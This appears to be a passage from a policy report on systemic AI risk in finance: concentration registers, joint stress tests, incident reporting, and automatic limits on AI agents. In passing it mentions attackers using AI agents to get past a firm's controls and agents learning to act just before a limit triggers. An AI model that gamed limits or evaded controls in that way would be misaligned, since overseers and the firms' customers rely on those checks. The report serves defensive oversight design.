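Here each s is one supplier's share of all loans. If three model providers have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, C is 0.46. But if the two largest providers rent the same data centre, the data centre's share is 90% and C rises to 0.82. A register that lists only direct suppliers would make the market look much more diverse than it is.

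European supervisors already do something similar for technology in general. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and many other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Supervisors used the combined registers to designate the first critical suppliers in November 2025. This shows that authorities can collect and merge registers, though it is too early to know whether doing so prevents failures. The registers also have gaps. The review firm sells the work of underwriters, so it might appear only in a bank's separate register of outsourced services, and some non-bank lenders may not have to keep either register.

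Much of GFMA's criticism concerns what firms can find out. Suppliers increasingly build AI into products that are not sold as AI, and even large financial firms may lack the bargaining power to make an AI provider disclose more. GFMA also argues that concentration among AI providers is a system-level risk, so authorities should not leave it to individual firms. But authorities can't manage this risk unless each lender at least tells them which model it uses.

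Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A list of which banks depend on which supplier would help competitors and help attackers even more. The Indian committee therefore wants regulators to anonymise institutions in the sector-wide register. Regulators could publish the anonymised version but keep a confidential one with names, which they would need to warn the right lenders about a flaw. They would have to protect the named version as carefully as other sensitive bank data.

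Exemptions for small firms could undo much of the benefit. The Financial Stability Board recommends lighter practices for firms that are small, simple or not closely connected to others. That makes sense for most paperwork, but ten small lenders that share one model can together be as important as a large bank without any of them knowing it. A short questionnaire for all firms would take a small lender perhaps a few hours a year.

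### Stress tests that several firms take together

Registers show which firms could fail together, but to learn what those firms would do next, authorities need tests in which each firm can react to the others. British lawmakers have called for AI-specific stress tests in finance, and the Financial Stability Board suggests joint tests with AI providers. Its draft also suggests asking those providers, for example, how they have tested their ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy.

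To test the ten lenders, the supervisor could present a mild recession and ask each how it would respond. Each might sensibly decide to stop lending to the high-risk band. In the second round, the supervisor would tell each lender that the other nine had decided the same. If high-risk borrowers default at 12% when they can refinance and at 24% when nobody will lend to them, the overall default rate on existing loans rises from 4% to 6.4% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 24%). A lender running the test alone would assume that its former customers could borrow elsewhere.

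Firms can share much of the preparation. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership between the British authorities and the financial industry, keeps a library of scenarios for firms to use. The library's 2026 edition added AI scenarios, including one in which an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit large-scale fraud. A small lender that could not write such a scenario itself can start from the library. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay also argues for shared infrastructure, because so many small businesses and public bodies use AI.

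Passing a test can create false confidence. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, but the test was not severe enough, and by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks. Supervisors can reduce the risk of false confidence by adding a reverse stress test and by publishing the weaknesses they find instead of a list of firms that passed.

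GFMA has the opposite worry, that supervisors will focus too much on extreme scenarios. It warns that firms could spend money on complex, untested recovery methods while neglecting basic protections, such as controlling who can access their systems. This is a fair objection to asking every firm to prepare for the worst imaginable cyberattack. It applies less to the test of the ten lenders, which needs only an ordinary recession and mainly produces information about how firms affect one another. GFMA itself lists correlated model failures during market stress among the risks that authorities may need to evaluate.

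Joint tests are the slowest of the six proposals and need the most staff. A supervisor could save time and staff by inviting only the largest firms and estimating the others' reactions from the register.

### Reports of near misses and multi-system incidents

Real events make better scenarios than imagined ones, but only if someone reports them. In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the country had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

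The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot writes that people trust the reporting system because reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. The system also protects the reporter's identity, and prompt reporting brings limited immunity for accidental violations. The pilot compares it with the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Linux Foundation has proposed. That exchange mainly covers security incidents, so a credit model that failed without an attack might fall outside its scope.

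In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report a mistake voluntarily. Authorities may therefore need two systems, a compulsory one for serious harm and a confidential one for near misses. The Indian committee suggested a compromise in which a bank would compensate affected customers but would not be penalised for an incident it had fully disclosed and promptly corrected.

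Collecting reports from several kinds of people also helps. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. In an AI failure, the lender, the provider and the review firm might each see a different part.

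Telecoms regulation offers a way to measure harm that is spread thinly. US phone companies must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the outage's length in minutes). For example, an outage qualifies if it affects 30,000 people for 30 minutes or 7,500 people for two hours.

A supervisor could count applicant-days in the same way. In the earlier five-day outage, an average of 1,000 people were waiting over the 25 working days until the backlog cleared, so the total is 25,000 applicant-days, or 2,500 per lender. A reporting threshold of 10,000 would catch the whole event but miss it at every lender. The rule therefore has to make someone add up the pieces:

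A provider or backup firm must report any event that causes more than 10,000 applicant-days of delay across all its customers. Lenders must report their delays to that firm within three days. Anyone may report a near miss confidentially, and the report should name the model version and suppliers involved. The authority must compare reports that name the same supplier.

Companies worry that AI incident reports will expose their secrets or be used against them in court. According to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, sceptics warn that broad mandates could raise compliance costs and the risk of litigation. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a voluntary US system with confidentiality guaranteed by law. Its forms would allow for a lot of information but require very little. This should encourage reporting, but if too few fields are compulsory,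 reports could omit the supplier's name, which analysts need to link related reports.

Companies may also have to report the same event several times. GFMA wants authorities to coordinate AI reports with existing cyber incident reports, and suggests the Financial Stability Board's common reporting format as a model. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A single form that authorities share would help with both problems. Some legal obstacles would remain. Rao and colleagues also note that activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent.

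The last difficulty is staffing. If 5,000 firms each sent five reports a month and each report took half an hour to review, the authority would need nearly 90 full-time staff. Software could group similar reports and pass on only the unusual ones, but if the authority used a language model for this, it would have to check the model for the same errors it was looking for in other systems.

### Automatic limits on what interacting systems may do

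Reports arrive too late to stop a cascade that takes minutes, so authorities and firms can limit in advance what an AI system may do without human involvement. The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft suggests requiring one or two people to approve an agent's transactions above a certain value, restricting its direct access to payment systems, and testing how it behaves with other agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (October 2026) reports that the Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

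A limit on single transactions can miss a problem made up of many small transactions. With a threshold of €10,000, an agent could make a hundred payments of €9,900 without asking anyone. Firms therefore also need limits on totals, such as the amount an agent may pay out in an hour.

Approval requests can also overwhelm the people who review them. If a bank's agents make 100,000 payments a day and 1% need approval, five people can handle them if each checks 200 a day. If a crisis raises the share to 10%, the bank needs 50 people. The rule should specify what happens when nobody answers. Holding a payment is usually safer than sending it, but a fund that misses a loan repayment because an approval was late could set off a new cascade. GFMA argues that automated checks can replace manual review for low-risk uses, which would leave people more time for riskier decisions.

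Limits inside each firm won't always stop firms' systems from reacting to one another. In the earlier credit card example, a rule aimed at the shared signal would have stopped the chain of card closures:

An automated system must not close a card because the borrower is using a larger share of their available credit, unless the amount they owe has also risen. If a lender's system closes more than twice its usual number of cards in a day, it must stop closing cards until a person has found out why.

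The first closure would still raise the share of available credit the borrower was using, but not the amount owed, so the other lenders' systems would leave their cards open. A lender would sometimes keep a card open for a borrower who really was in trouble, but it could still act on other evidence, such as a missed payment.

Aircraft have coordinated limits of this kind. When two planes are on a collision course, their warning systems exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed its instruction to descend, but the other, whose system instructed it to climb, descended because an air traffic controller had told it to. The planes collided and 71 people died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the warning system if it conflicts with the controller. A rule for AI agents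 likewise has to settle in advance whether a person or the automatic limit has the final decision.

In stock markets, a badly designed limit can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, each time reaching the second within minutes of the market reopening. Many analysts blamed investors who rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the rule that week.

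The two limits were so close together that reaching the first prompted traders to sell. Supervisors of AI agents could set limits further apart, or slow trading gradually instead of stopping it at a known point. They should also test a limit in a simulated market first, since agents may learn to act just before it takes effect.

### What authorities can do now and what needs new law

Some of these requirements need no legislation. India went from proposal to draft guidance in less than a year. The committee reported in August 2025, and the Reserve Bank of India (2026) invited comments until 24 July on draft principles for model risk that cover AI and models bought from suppliers. A central bank can do this because it already supervises the firms concerned. Authorities in other industries often lack that power.

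| Requirement | Possible now through guidance or standards | Needs new law |
|---|---|---|
| Events that force reassessment | Bank supervisors' guidance; European standards and the Commission's planned monitoring template | Making outside events a trigger for a new conformity assessment under the AI Act |
| Rehearsed fallbacks | Drills for supervised financial firms | Compulsory joint drills in most other industries |
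| Registers | Questions to supervised firms; existing EU registers of technology contracts | A duty on AI providers to list their customers for an authority |
| Joint stress tests | Tests of supervised firms and designated critical suppliers | Compulsory participation by other AI providers |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Voluntary systems; a regulator's promise not to use its own penalties | Compulsory near-miss reports; confidentiality that binds courts and other agencies |
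| Automatic limits | Rules of exchanges and financial supervisors; limits that firms set themselves | Common limits for agents that work across unregulated industries |

Guidance is quick to write and easy to correct, so it suits triggers and thresholds that will probably be wrong at first. A supervisor could raise the unemployment trigger from 0.5 to 0.7 points after two false alarms, while a legislature might take years to change the same figure in a statute. A firm outside the supervisor's authority can ignore the guidance, though, and the company behind the ten lenders' model may be one. The supervisor can tell the lenders to buy only from providers that accept certain terms, but GFMA's point about bargaining power applies here, especially if there is no other suitable model.

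Guidance alone cannot fully protect people who report mistakes. The US aviation regulator could promise pilots leniency because the penalties it waived were its own. An AI regulator could make the same promise to a lender, but it could not stop a customer from suing or another agency from demanding the report. ARI therefore wants legal guarantees, and a Federation of American Scientists proposal would have Congress establish the reporting system. Congress would also have to decide who pays for the staff. Until it does, the register is the cheapest place to start, because a supervisor with authority over the ten lenders can send them three questions now.
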